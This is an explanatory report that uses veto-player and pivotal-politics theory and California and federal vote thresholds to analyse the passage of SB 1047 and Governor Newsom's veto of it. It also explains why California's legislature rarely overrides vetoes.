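# Veto players and supermajority thresholds facing frontier AI safety bills

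## Who can stop a bill, and how many votes each stage requires

A frontier AI safety bill puts duties on developers of the most capable AI models in order to prevent severe harm. In the United States, it must pass both chambers of the legislature like any other bill, and then it goes to the governor or, for a bill in Congress, to the president. If the executive vetoes it, the legislature can still make it law through an override, a second vote that usually requires two-thirds of each chamber. In the United States Senate, opponents can also filibuster, using unlimited debate to keep a bill from a final vote, and ending that debate takes 60 of the 100 senators. A bill with majority support can therefore fail, and the number of votes its sponsors need depends on who objects.

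California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a month after the Assembly voted on it in August 2024. FastDemocracy's page on the act (2024) lists 48 Assembly members who voted for it. Before training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety protocol. The bill would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would have required yearly outside audits and allowed the state's attorney general to sue.

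### Veto players

In political science, a veto player is a person or body that can stop a bill. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines it as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary for a change of the status quo, which here means the law that stays in force if the bill fails. A president is an individual veto player, while a legislative chamber is a collective one that agrees by majority vote.

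Tsebelis then considers all the policies that could replace the status quo, given who has to agree. He calls this set the winset. Someone who decides alone can move the law to any point that he or she likes better than the present one. Once a second person has to agree, only the points that both of them like better remain available. The general result follows from the same reasoning. Let P₁ be the set of proposals that the first player prefers to the status quo, P₂ the set that the second prefers, and so on. With n veto players the winset is the overlap of all n sets:

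Wₙ = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

Another veto player brings one more set into the overlap, so

Wₙ₊₁ = Wₙ ∩ Pₙ₊₁ ⊆ Wₙ

Adding a veto player can shrink the range of laws that can pass or leave it unchanged, but can never widen it, because any new law must still be accepted by all the existing veto players.

Adding a veto player leaves the winset unchanged if the new player likes everything the others could already agree on. For example, a governor who shares the legislature's views has a formal veto but doesn't make a bill harder to pass. The number of veto players is therefore a poor guide to a bill's chances, and Tsebelis adds two further conditions. One is the distance between veto players. If one of two veto players moves further from the other along the same line, the winset shrinks or at best stays the same size.

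Chambers and governors also differ in cohesion. Suppose a chamber's centre of opinion lies at distance d from the status quo. Every proposal that can win a majority there lies within d + 2r of that centre, where the radius r depends on how the members' views are spread. For one person r is zero, so a governor rejects anything further from his or her own ideal than the present law is. A divided chamber may accept something slightly further from its centre than the present law is, because sponsors can build different majorities for different proposals. In large chambers r is usually small, so this difference may matter little in practice.

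In the article, Tsebelis takes no position on whether having many veto players is good, because people who dislike the status quo will want a system that can change it quickly and people who like it will want the opposite. His later book, *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002), also aims to compare institutions without ranking them. He adds that a small winset can prevent even the changes that remain possible. If the only law everyone would accept is slightly different from the present one, the players may not bother to spend the time and favours needed to negotiate it.

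An executive whose veto the legislature can override only partly fits the definition of a veto player. Tsebelis counts presidents as veto players, but two-thirds of both chambers can change the law without a president's agreement. More precisely, the executive is a veto player over every bill with less than two-thirds support. Seeing what difference this makes requires looking at individual votes in the chambers.

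### Pivotal legislators and the gridlock interval

If the members of a chamber are ranked from most to least favourable to a bill, the pivotal legislator is the one whose vote completes the number required. In a chamber of 100, that is the 51st member if the bill needs 51 votes, and the 67th, who likes the bill less, if it needs 67. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Keith Krehbiel argued that the vote that matters in Congress is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority. Contrary to the common complaint of the time, he concluded that gridlock is normal even when one party holds both Congress and the presidency, and that divided government has little effect on how much legislation passes.

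In a small example of the model, a single chamber has 15 members who disagree only about how strict the law on AI developers should be. Member 1 wants a strictness of 1, member 2 a strictness of 2, and so on up to member 15. Each member votes for a bill if it would bring the law closer to the strictness they want. A majority is 8 votes, 60 percent is 9, and two-thirds is 10.

Suppose bills pass by majority rule, the law stands at 5, and someone proposes 8. Members 7 to 15 are closer to 8 than to 5, so the bill passes with 9 votes. If the law already stands at 8, nothing can pass, because a stricter bill attracts at most members 9 to 15 and a looser one at most members 1 to 7, which is 7 votes either way. If the law stands anywhere else, at least 8 members would like a move towards 8, so some bill can win. The gridlock interval is the range of existing policies that no bill can change, and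 under majority rule it is the single point 8, the position of the middle member.

Under a 60 percent rule, a stricter law needs 9 of the 15 votes. The nine members most in favour are 7 to 15, so member 7 is pivotal and will oppose a stricter law if the current one is already at 7 or above. Likewise, a looser law needs the vote of member 9, who will oppose it if the current law is at 9 or below. A law anywhere from 7 to 9 therefore cannot be changed. If the law is at 7.5, for example, eight members want it stricter, but they are one vote short.

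*A veto with a two-thirds override.* Now the chamber uses majority rule again, and a governor who wants a strictness of 3 can veto its bills. The governor will accept bills that loosen a strict law, so these still need only 8 votes. But the governor will veto any tightening of a law that stands at 3 or above, and supporters then need 10 votes to override. The ten members most favourable to tightening are 6 to 15, so member 6 is pivotal and the gridlock interval runs from 6 to 8. If the chamber could not override vetoes, the interval would run from 3 to 8, so the override rule makes it possible to change laws between 3 and 6. If the chamber also has the 60 percent rule, as the Senate in effect does, the interval runs from 6 to 9.

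If the law is again at 5, with the governor at 3 and no 60 percent rule, the majority's favourite bill, at 8, still gets its 9 votes, but the governor vetoes it. That is one vote short of the 10 needed to override. Member 6 prefers the present law, one step away, to a law at 8, two steps away. The sponsors can win this member's vote by cutting the bill to 6.9, and the override then succeeds, but they give up about a third of the change they wanted. Notes on Krehbiel's book at adambrown.info describe the same pattern in Congress, where new laws tend to end up near the pivots and not at the median unless the status quo is far from the middle, so change is incremental and passes by supermajorities.

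If the law stands at 6.5 instead, weakening the bill does not help. Nine members want a stricter law, but member 6 opposes any tightening, so no draft can get the 10 votes needed to override a veto. A change in the governor's views helps only if it is large enough. If the governor moves from 3 to 5, every tightening still meets a veto. If the governor moves to 7, past member 6, a bill at 7.4 gets signed with 9 votes. The American dispute over family leave was in this position, according to MIT OpenCourseWare slides on the model, with the status quo between the middle member and the override pivot on the president's side. Congress twice passed family leave bills that President George H. W. Bush vetoed, and a law followed in 1993, within weeks of Bill Clinton taking office.

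This analysis depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that all disagreement fits on one line. In Tsebelis's standard counterexample, three legislators, none with a majority alone, vote on the size of two budgets, defence and social security. Unless their preferred combinations lie on a straight line, some majority can defeat any status quo, and under majority rule the gridlock interval disappears. SB 1047 had several such dimensions, including the computing threshold, the audits and a plan for a public computing cluster, and a sponsor can sometimes win a vote on one by making a concession on another. The second assumption is that members vote on the content of a bill, so that whoever voted for it before a veto will vote for it again afterwards. Krehbiel's theory largely leaves out parties. A legislator who likes a bill may still refuse to humiliate a governor of the same party, which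 would put the override pivot further away than the first roll call suggests.

### The thresholds in California and Congress

The number of votes required depends on the fraction a rule sets and on whether that fraction is of all the seats in a chamber or only of the members who vote.

| Stage | Lower chamber | Senate | Fraction of | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: pass a bill | 41 of 80 | 21 of 40 | All seats | State constitution, Article IV, section 8 |
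| California: override a veto | 54 of 80 | 27 of 40 | All seats | State constitution, Article IV, section 10 |
| Congress: pass a bill | 218 of 435 | 51 of 100 | Members voting | House Rule XX; Senate precedent |
| Congress: end debate (cloture) | No such stage | 60 of 100 | All sitting senators | Senate Rule XXII |
| Congress: override a veto | 290 of 435 | 67 of 100 | Members voting | US Constitution, Article I, section 7 |

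*The figures for Congress assume that every seat is filled and, where the rule counts members voting, that everyone votes.*

Article IV of the California constitution (State of California, 2017) requires "a majority of the membership of each house" to pass a bill and two-thirds of the membership to override a veto. Passing a bill therefore takes 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly and 21 in the 40-seat Senate, and an override takes 54 and 27. The California Budget Center, a research group in Sacramento, gives the same numbers. Passage requires an absolute majority, meaning more than half of all seats, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a no vote. If ten Assembly members are absent, a bill still needs 41 votes from the remaining 70.

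Elizabeth Rybicki's *Voting and Quorum Procedures in the House of Representatives* (2023) explains that a House bill needs more yes votes than no votes, so a tie defeats it, and that the quorum (the number of members who must be present) is 218 when no seat is vacant. The Senate also ordinarily requires a majority of the members voting, which is 51 if all 100 senators vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super-Majority Votes in the Senate* (2010). The vice president may vote to break a tie, so 50 senators are enough if the vice president votes with them.

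The Constitution requires a vote of "two thirds of that House" to override a veto, but doesn't specify whether absent members count. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Missouri Pacific Railway Company v. State of Kansas* (1919) that the phrase means two-thirds of a quorum, not of the whole body. Members who answer "present" aren't counted either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2026). The figures 290 and 67 are therefore maximums. With 400 representatives voting, an override needs 267. In theory, 146 representatives and 34 senators could override a veto if only a bare quorum voted in each chamber. Sponsors can't count on that, since a contested veto brings opponents to the floor, but three absences lower the House requirement by two votes, which can matter in a close count.

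Cloture, the Senate vote that ends debate, resembles the California rule more than it does the federal override. Rule XXII of the *Standing Rules of the Senate* requires "three-fifths of the Senators duly chosen and sworn", whether or not they vote. That is 60 votes as long as no more than one seat is vacant. When 90 senators vote, an override also needs 60 votes. The override is harder than cloture only when more than 90 vote.

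These differences also determine whether opponents have to vote. In California, 14 senators or 27 Assembly members can sustain a veto by being absent. In the U.S. Senate, 41 members can block cloture the same way. But the 34 senators or 146 representatives needed to sustain a president's veto at full attendance have to vote no. Opponents of an override need to succeed in only one chamber. A vetoed bill goes back first to the chamber where it began, and in Congress, if the override fails there, the other chamber never votes on it.

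A bill can become law without the executive's signature. In California, a bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor returns it by the constitutional deadline. That deadline is 30 September for bills passed just before the end of the legislature's two-year session, as SB 1047 was. A federal bill becomes law if the president neither signs nor returns it within ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. If Congress adjourns for good before the ten days are up, an unsigned bill dies, which is called a pocket veto.

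Some thresholds are also easier to change than others. Neither chamber of Congress can waive a supermajority that the Constitution sets, as Jane Hudiburg of the Congressional Research Service notes. The 60-vote requirement is a Senate rule, which the Senate can change. Changing it through the ordinary process is difficult, because Rule XXII requires two-thirds of the senators present and voting to end debate on a change to the rules.

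### Minimum winning coalitions

Sponsors who know the thresholds still have to decide how many supporters to seek. William Riker gave the classic answer in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). He argued that when politicians compete for a fixed prize and know how everyone will act, they will form minimum winning coalitions, which win but would lose if any member left. They will stop there because each surplus member takes a share of the winnings and contributes nothing to the victory.

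An extra senator who votes for a safety law takes nothing from its other supporters, because they aren't dividing a fixed prize. But sponsors may have to make concessions to win extra votes. In the example with 15 members, they had to move the bill from 8 to 6.9 to win the tenth vote. Riker's reasoning holds to the extent that reluctant members ask for such concessions. It holds less well when sponsors are unsure of the count, as they nearly always are. A coalition of exactly 41 fails if one member falls ill, so a careful sponsor gathers a few more votes than the bill needs.

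To become law, an ordinary California bill needs the votes of at least 41 Assembly members and 21 senators if the governor signs it or takes no action, and 54 Assembly members and 27 senators if the governor vetoes it. The governor's consent thus replaces 13 votes in the Assembly and 6 in the Senate. In Congress, if opponents filibuster, a bill needs 218 representatives and 60 senators with the president's consent, or 290 representatives and 67 senators without it. The president's consent replaces 72 votes in the House but only 7 in the Senate, because ending a filibuster already takes 60 votes.

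The coalitions behind successful bills in Congress are usually bipartisan and well above a bare majority, which looks odd under Riker's theory. Krehbiel's theory accounts for these coalitions because it holds that a bare majority is not enough to win.

A California bill can pass the Assembly with 41 votes, but overriding a veto takes 54 votes there and 27 in the Senate. If the governor is determined to veto a bill, it fails with 53 Assembly votes just as it does with 41. The 12 additional votes matter only if they make the governor reconsider.

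## Comparing SB 1047's votes with the thresholds, and judging whether the governor would sign

The California Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 votes to 9. Both votes easily exceeded the majorities needed for passage, which are 41 in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. The Senate also had three votes more than the 27 needed to override a veto, but the Assembly was six short of its 54. Unless six more Assembly members supported an override, the bill needed the consent of the governor, Gavin Newsom.

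### How each chamber voted

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) names the members who voted yes and no. Sorting the whole membership by party gives this breakdown:

| Assembly, 28 August 2024 | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 46 | 2 | 48 |
| No | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| No vote recorded | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| All members | 62 | 17 | 79 |

*One of the 80 seats was vacant.*

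Assembly Democrats held eight more seats than an override requires, so they could have overridden a veto there without Republican votes. But sixteen of them did not vote for the bill. Two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes, and without them the bill would have been eight votes short of the override threshold.

Other counts of the same vote circulated at the time. Ghaffary (2024) reported it in Bloomberg that evening as 41 to 9, with 41 being the minimum needed to pass. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, gave 49 to 15. Assembly members may change their votes afterwards as long as the outcome stays the same, according to the public broadcaster KPBS (2024), which probably explains the differences. If so, seven of the 48 yes votes came after the bill had passed. Those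 seven are weaker evidence of support than the first 41 because they could not affect the outcome.

The Senate had first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, with seven senators not recorded, as LegiScan's *Votes* confirms. The party split is less certain. CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit newsroom in Sacramento, counted 94 Democrats in the whole legislature that April, which leaves 32 in the Senate, matching the number of yes votes in May. One of them, Marie Alvarado-Gil, became a Republican in early August, and the nine no votes later that month match the number of Republicans then in the Senate. Both totals are consistent with party-line votes but don't prove them, and Wiener's office called the August vote bipartisan.

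Opposition grew as the bill advanced. No one voted against it in three Senate policy and budget committees, but Assembly committee votes went from 8–0 in June to 9–1 in July and 11–3 in mid-August, according to the California Legislature's record of actions. Wiener weakened the bill over the same months. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that he dropped a proposed state agency for large models, removed the threat of perjury charges for developers who wrongly certified a model as safe, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He also exempted developers who spend less than $10 million adapting an existing model. Some of these changes came from Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco. The amendments may have won the bill votes it would otherwise have lost, but it still fell short of 54.

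### Where six more votes could have come from

The most obvious sources of additional votes were the nine Democrats without a recorded vote: Tasha Boerner, Wendy Carrillo, Sabrina Cervantes, Corey Jackson, Stephanie Nguyen, Liz Ortega, Sharon Quirk-Silva, Freddie Rodriguez and Carlos Villapudua. Yes votes from any six would have brought the Assembly total to 54.

Most of the nine Democrats without a recorded vote seem to have been present. The Assembly's Journal lists 77 members voting on a housing bill immediately before SB 1047, and 77 voting on a product safety bill immediately after it. Only Cervantes and Ortega are missing from both lists, so they were probably absent. The other seven Democrats, and all six Republicans without a recorded vote on SB 1047, voted on both of those bills. Nguyen was presiding during the SB 1047 vote, but that doesn't explain why she didn't vote, because she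 had voted on three other bills from the chair earlier that afternoon.

Most of the nine Assembly Democrats with no recorded vote on SB 1047 seem to have chosen not to support it, rather than missed the vote through routine inattention. Democrats in the legislature vote against bills less than 1 percent of the time and have no vote recorded about 4.5 percent of the time, according to CalMatters' analysis of more than a million votes. At those rates, fewer than one of the Assembly's 62 Democrats would have voted against a given bill, and about three would have had no vote recorded. On SB 1047, seven voted against and nine had no vote recorded. The comparison is rough because the averages include committee votes and many uncontroversial bills.

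Because a California bill needs a majority of all seats to pass, not voting blocks it as effectively as voting no, and gives less offence. In 2023, Democratic leaders briefly took a committee assignment from Jasmeet Bains after she cast the only Democratic vote against a Newsom bill on petrol prices. Bill Essayli, one of the Republicans with no recorded vote on SB 1047, told CalMatters that he had learned to abstain to avoid retaliation, and called not voting "a polite 'no'". He also had the highest rate of missed votes in the legislature, so a missed vote on any single bill is weak evidence of his position.

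Other members withhold their votes to keep negotiating. Mike Gatto, a former Democratic member, said this can be a way of telling a sponsor "Court me". In LAist's *California lawmakers keep dodging tough bills by not voting*, Bains said she usually doesn't vote when she dislikes the current version of a bill but thinks its author can still fix it. Nguyen called abstaining a responsible choice for a lawmaker who doesn't fully support a bill. Former lawmakers also said members fear wealthy lobbying organisations, which have come to expect Democrats to abstain rather than vote no.

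An abstainer who wants an amendment is a possible yes, while one who opposes the bill but abstains out of politeness is a no. The roll call doesn't show which of the nine Democrats had which motive. Suppose each had an even chance of switching to yes, independently of the others, and all 48 existing supporters still voted yes. The chance of gaining at least six votes would then be about one in four. If only the seven who were present could be persuaded, it would be about one in sixteen.

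The seven Democrats who voted no were less promising: Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. Their caucus rarely votes no, so a recorded no suggests firm opposition, and a member who reverses it has to explain why. The six Republicans with no recorded vote included their leader, James Gallagher, who told CalMatters that Republicans sometimes share a bill's aim but won't vote for wording they had no chance to change.

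Any bargaining with these members had to happen before the bill passed. Sponsors can amend a bill while it is moving through the legislature, but an override is a vote on the text the governor vetoed. An override would also have meant Democrats overruling a governor of their own party, and the legislature never held the vote.

### What sponsors could know about the governor before the veto

The bill's 48 Assembly votes were short of the 54 needed to override a veto, so its sponsors had to focus on persuading Newsom to sign it. The legislature sent him the bill on 9 September, and he had until the end of the month to decide.

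A forecast can start from the governor's past veto rate. He vetoed 189 of the 1,206 bills that reached him in 2024, or 15.7 percent, compared with an average of 15 percent over the previous decade (Micheli, 2024, *Some Stats on 2024 Gubernatorial Bill Actions*). LAist reported a rate of about 18 percent for the bills he acted on after the legislature adjourned on 31 August. At a rate of 15 percent, the odds against a veto are about 5.7 to 1. To think a veto more likely than a signature, a forecaster would need evidence that is more than about 5.7 times as common before vetoes as before signatures.

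That is less demanding than it sounds, because the average includes many bills with no organised opponents, and SB 1047 had plenty. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Technology trade associations wrote to Newsom on 30 August that it would harm innovation, the state's economy and national security (SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024)). Opposition from his own party was more unusual. On 15 August, before the Assembly voted, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked him to veto it. They included Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, who represented parts of Silicon Valley. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also objected.

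In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that the standards and tests developers would need to comply with the bill didn't yet exist in usable form. They also argued that the bill would discourage developers from publishing their models openly, while models published in other states would still reach California over the internet. They thought the subject should be left to the federal government. They supported the bill's provisions for a public computing cluster, whistleblower protection, and public reporting by developers. Rivas still voted for the bill.

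Newsom's remarks were the strongest evidence of whether he would sign. He doesn't usually comment on pending bills, but at a Salesforce conference on 17 September he said he was worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) quotes him as adding, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical". He signed several of those bills at the conference, including some against deceptive AI-altered content. In 2023, he had vetoed a bill that would have required a human operator in heavy driverless trucks.

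Supporters also had a serious case for signing. Wiener argued that the bill mostly made the largest developers' existing promises enforceable, and that it covered only the most powerful systems. He also argued that California had to act because Congress had passed almost no major technology regulation in decades. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill, and Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. More than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed a letter urging Newsom to approve it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*.

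Newsom presented himself as undecided, telling the newspaper that the decision on a bill like this one could depend on "who the last person on the call was". But he rarely discusses pending bills, and he had volunteered a worry about this one's effect on a major state industry. Prominent members of his party had also made a veto politically easier. Sponsors had no comparable evidence that he would sign. By the third week of September, a veto was probably the likelier outcome, even starting from a base veto rate of 15 percent.

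### The objections in the veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he accepted much of the case for legislation. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers should adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences. He also wrote that California might be right to act alone if Congress didn't, which put him at odds with Lofgren and Eshoo. But he rejected the way the bill chose whom to regulate and the evidence behind it.

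SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". A redraft could meet this objection by lowering the threshold or adding a category for small models with dangerous abilities. But that would bring in smaller companies, and many opponents were already complaining about the burdens on them.

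Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). Other critics doubted that this was a real reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argued that a broader bill would have been more likely to meet a veto. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he quotes, pointed out good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including keeping the market open to startups.

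The spatial model in the previous section supports the critics here. If Newsom wanted a stricter law than SB 1047, the bill was closer to what he wanted than no law was, and he should have signed it and asked for more. His objection could justify a veto only if a narrow law would have made a broader one harder to pass, or if false reassurance would have done more harm than the bill's safeguards would have done good. Newsom asserted a version of the second claim but did not argue for it.

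The governor also objected that the bill's design ignored how a system would be used, including whether it would work in a high-risk setting, make critical decisions or handle sensitive data. He complained that a large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic tasks. This was an objection to the bill's basic approach, which put duties on the developer before release. An industry coalition had made nearly the same complaint in August, writing that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse" (NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024)).

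Mowshowitz answered that the bill didn't regulate functions, only whether a model was safe to release. A general-purpose model can be used for almost any task, and once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall them. On this view, a rule about uses comes too late to prevent a catastrophe. He and the policy analyst Dean Ball also warned that regulating each use separately could burden AI companies and their customers more than SB 1047 would have.

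The disagreement is about where the danger comes from. Regulating uses makes sense for an AI system that wrongly refuses someone a loan, because the harm depends on where a company deploys it, but it works poorly if the worry is that a model can help a stranger build a biological weapon. SB 1047 was meant to prevent that second kind of harm, so no redraft could fully satisfy Newsom on this point and remain the same bill.

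Newsom wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. This was the easiest objection to meet, because it could be answered with a study and some time. On the day of the veto, he announced that three experts would help the state develop guardrails: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Tino Cuéllar, who sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee on responsible computing research; and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley.

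Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Their involvement is some evidence of the bill's quality, but it isn't conclusive because other researchers disagreed. More fundamentally, there is no track record for a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Newsom had agreed that the state shouldn't wait for one, but he didn't say how much evidence short of that would be enough.

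In his veto message, Newsom also asks for a framework that can adapt as the technology changes. A redrafted bill could provide this by requiring an agency to review the definitions at fixed intervals. Wiener complained that Newsom called the risks urgent and then asked for caution, but urgency and caution are compatible if the law is easy to update.

Newsom had focused on the harm to innovation in his September remarks, but he wrote little about it in his veto message. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and mentioned the risk of curtailing innovation in one clause. Wiener had already answered that worry in August, when he told Lofgren in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that safety and innovation were complementary.

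Wiener also objected to the timing, saying he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. He told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the governor's office hadn't engaged with his office as the bill moved through the legislature (KQED's *California Blinks*). By contrast, when Newsom vetoed a second bill on driverless trucks the same weekend, he said he had offered several amendments that the legislature hadn't accepted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

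### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Supporters of the bill mostly blamed the technology industry. Teri Olle, whose organisation Economic Security California Action co-sponsored it, said the veto showed the power of a "deep pocketed" industry. Piper thought Newsom had given in to lobbyists. There is circumstantial evidence for this. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall, according to the Los Angeles Times. Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, though that sum covered dozens of other policies. Newsom's objection about models and uses was also one the industry had made.

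But Newsom has signed laws that the industry fought. That same year he approved limits on "addictive feeds" for children, which two trade groups whose members include the largest technology companies had opposed. One of them, NetChoice, had already sued to block a children's privacy law he signed in 2022. The industry was also divided over SB 1047, and the bill's supporters lobbied him hard too. So company opposition alone doesn't predict his vetoes very well.

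The simplest explanation is that Newsom thought the bill would hurt California's AI industry and doubted that it would prevent much harm. This fits what he said in September before announcing a decision, and his long public enthusiasm for technology, which he wrote a 2013 book about using in government. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested to KQED that uncertainty may have been enough to lead to a veto. A politician who can't judge the technical arguments, and hears many people in the industry call a bill dangerous, may see a veto as safer.

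This explanation doesn't easily account for the veto message's complaint that the bill covered too few models. A governor worried about a chilling effect on developers should have welcomed a narrow bill. Mowshowitz concluded that Newsom had given a reason that sounded better than his real one, although Ball took at least part of the message at face value. The complaint about coverage probably mattered less to the decision than the worry about innovation. Newsom's remarks at the conference don't show whether he reached that worry on his own or took it from the companies, since he would have said the same things either way.

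National ambition is a weaker explanation. Although Newsom's presidential hopes were presumably on hold because Kamala Harris was the Democratic candidate, some observers told KQED that he might not want to make enemies among the people getting rich from AI. But a future candidate also needs Hollywood and the unions, and the actors' union wanted him to sign. Wiener's office cited polls showing overwhelming public support for the bill. Ambition gave Newsom reasons both to sign and to veto, so it explains little unless we know which donors and voters he cared about most.

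On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, the governor signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047. He was therefore willing to sign some law on frontier AI safety, and the bill's contents affected his decision. But the signing does not show whether he vetoed SB 1047 because he had honest doubts about its design or because he was listening to the companies, since lighter duties would have addressed either concern.

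## Why California's legislature does not override vetoes

The legislature had two months to override Newsom's veto of SB 1047 but, as usual in California, did not hold a vote. It last overrode the veto of a bill in 1979. Governors have vetoed about 9,500 bills since 1980, including many that had passed both chambers with more than enough votes for an override.

### How an override works

Article IV, section 10 of the *California Constitution*, as published by Justia, requires the chamber where a vetoed bill began to enter the governor's objections in its journal and "proceed to reconsider" the bill. The other chamber takes up the bill only if two-thirds of the first chamber votes for it in a recorded roll call. SB 1047 began in the Senate, so the Senate would have had to vote first. The governor can also cut individual spending items while signing the rest of a bill, and the legislature can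 restore each item through the same process.

The legislature's duty to "reconsider" a vetoed bill does not require it to hold a vote. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), a supplement to the chamber's daily agenda, lists each vetoed bill with the governor's message, the words "Vote required: 27", and the question of whether the bill shall become law despite the governor's objections. In Capitol Weekly's *Considering vetoed bills in California* (2025), the lobbyist Chris Micheli treats this listing as all the reconsideration that the constitution requires.

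Joint Rule 58.5 gives the legislature 60 calendar days to act on a veto, not counting days when both chambers are in recess. If nobody acts, the bill comes off the agenda and the veto stands, according to the California Globe, a Sacramento news site. The time available depends on the year of the legislature's two-year session, which starts after each general election. In the first year, members leave in mid-September, the governor finishes signing and vetoing bills in October, and members return in January with about two months to override a veto without taking any special step.

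### Whether the legislature could have taken up SB 1047

SB 1047 passed at the end of the session's second year, when the timetable is much less convenient for an override. The California Legislature's joint rules for the 2023–24 session put both chambers in recess from 1 September 2024 until the session ended on 30 November. Newsom vetoed the bill during that recess, on 29 September, so the 60-day period for overriding the veto never started. The real deadline was the end of the session, 62 days after the veto.

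An override in that period would have been lawful. The constitution bars both chambers from passing most bills after 31 August of an even-numbered year, but it exempts "bills passed after being vetoed by the Governor". The legislature would only have had to reconvene. Joint Rule 52 lets the Senate's leader and the Assembly's speaker recall it by joint proclamation, on their own initiative or at the request of ten members.

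If either leader refuses, ten members can start a petition, and a chamber reconvenes if two-thirds of its members sign. The petition must name a date no more than 20 days ahead, and the signatures must arrive at least ten days before that date. Without the leaders' help, supporters of SB 1047 would therefore have had at most ten days to collect 27 signatures in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. They would have needed as many signatures to begin the debate as votes to override the veto, and they would have had to collect them during an election campaign in which every Assembly seat was on the ballot.

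In even-numbered years, the legislature can override a veto after its final recess begins only if it is recalled before the session ends. The journalist David Dayen overlooked this power of recall when he wrote in The American Prospect in 2023 that overrides are impossible in those years because the legislature that returns is newly elected. The California Globe made the opposite error by starting the 60 days when members return from the final recess, when the session is over and the vetoed bill has died. The Assembly's notice on the 2024 vetoes, quoted by Capitol Weekly, gave 30 November as the date of final adjournment. The California Legislature's last recorded action on SB 1047 is from the day of the veto: "Consideration of Governor's veto pending."

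A sponsor who expects a veto therefore has a reason to pass the bill in an odd-numbered year, because the legislature can then vote on an override without being recalled. The override needs the same number of votes either way.

### The last override and the attempts since

California's legislature last overrode the veto of a whole bill in July 1979 and the veto of a budget item in February 1980, according to Micheli's *Data on California Veto Overrides*, so sources that date the last override to either year are right. Two bills became law over Governor Jerry Brown's vetoes within 11 days that July. One gave state employees a retroactive pay rise, and the other restricted insurance sales by bank holding companies. The 1980 budget item was an appropriation in SB 190.

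Overrides were already uncommon by then. Vassar (2012), in *Blakeslee Attempts Veto Override*, listed those since 1921:

| Year | Governor | Majority in Senate / Assembly | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | James Rolph (Republican) | Republican / Republican | 17 |
| 1939 | Culbert Olson (Democrat) | Republican / Democratic | 3 |
| 1941 | Culbert Olson (Democrat) | Republican / Democratic | 8 |
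| 1946 | Earl Warren (Republican) | Republican / Republican | 1 |
| 1974 | Ronald Reagan (Republican) | Democratic / Democratic | 1 |
| 1977 | Jerry Brown (Democrat) | Democratic / Democratic | 1 |
| 1979 | Jerry Brown (Democrat) | Democratic / Democratic | 3 |

Of these 34 overrides, 28 came in three years. The legislature overrode Rolph 11 times in one day during a fight over economic policy in the Depression, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Once California's governor vetoes a bill, lawmakers almost never challenge the decision*. In March 1980, the newspaper compared Brown's veto to "a popgun" and reported that he had been overridden four times in eight months, which fits Vassar's count of three for 1979 plus the budget item.

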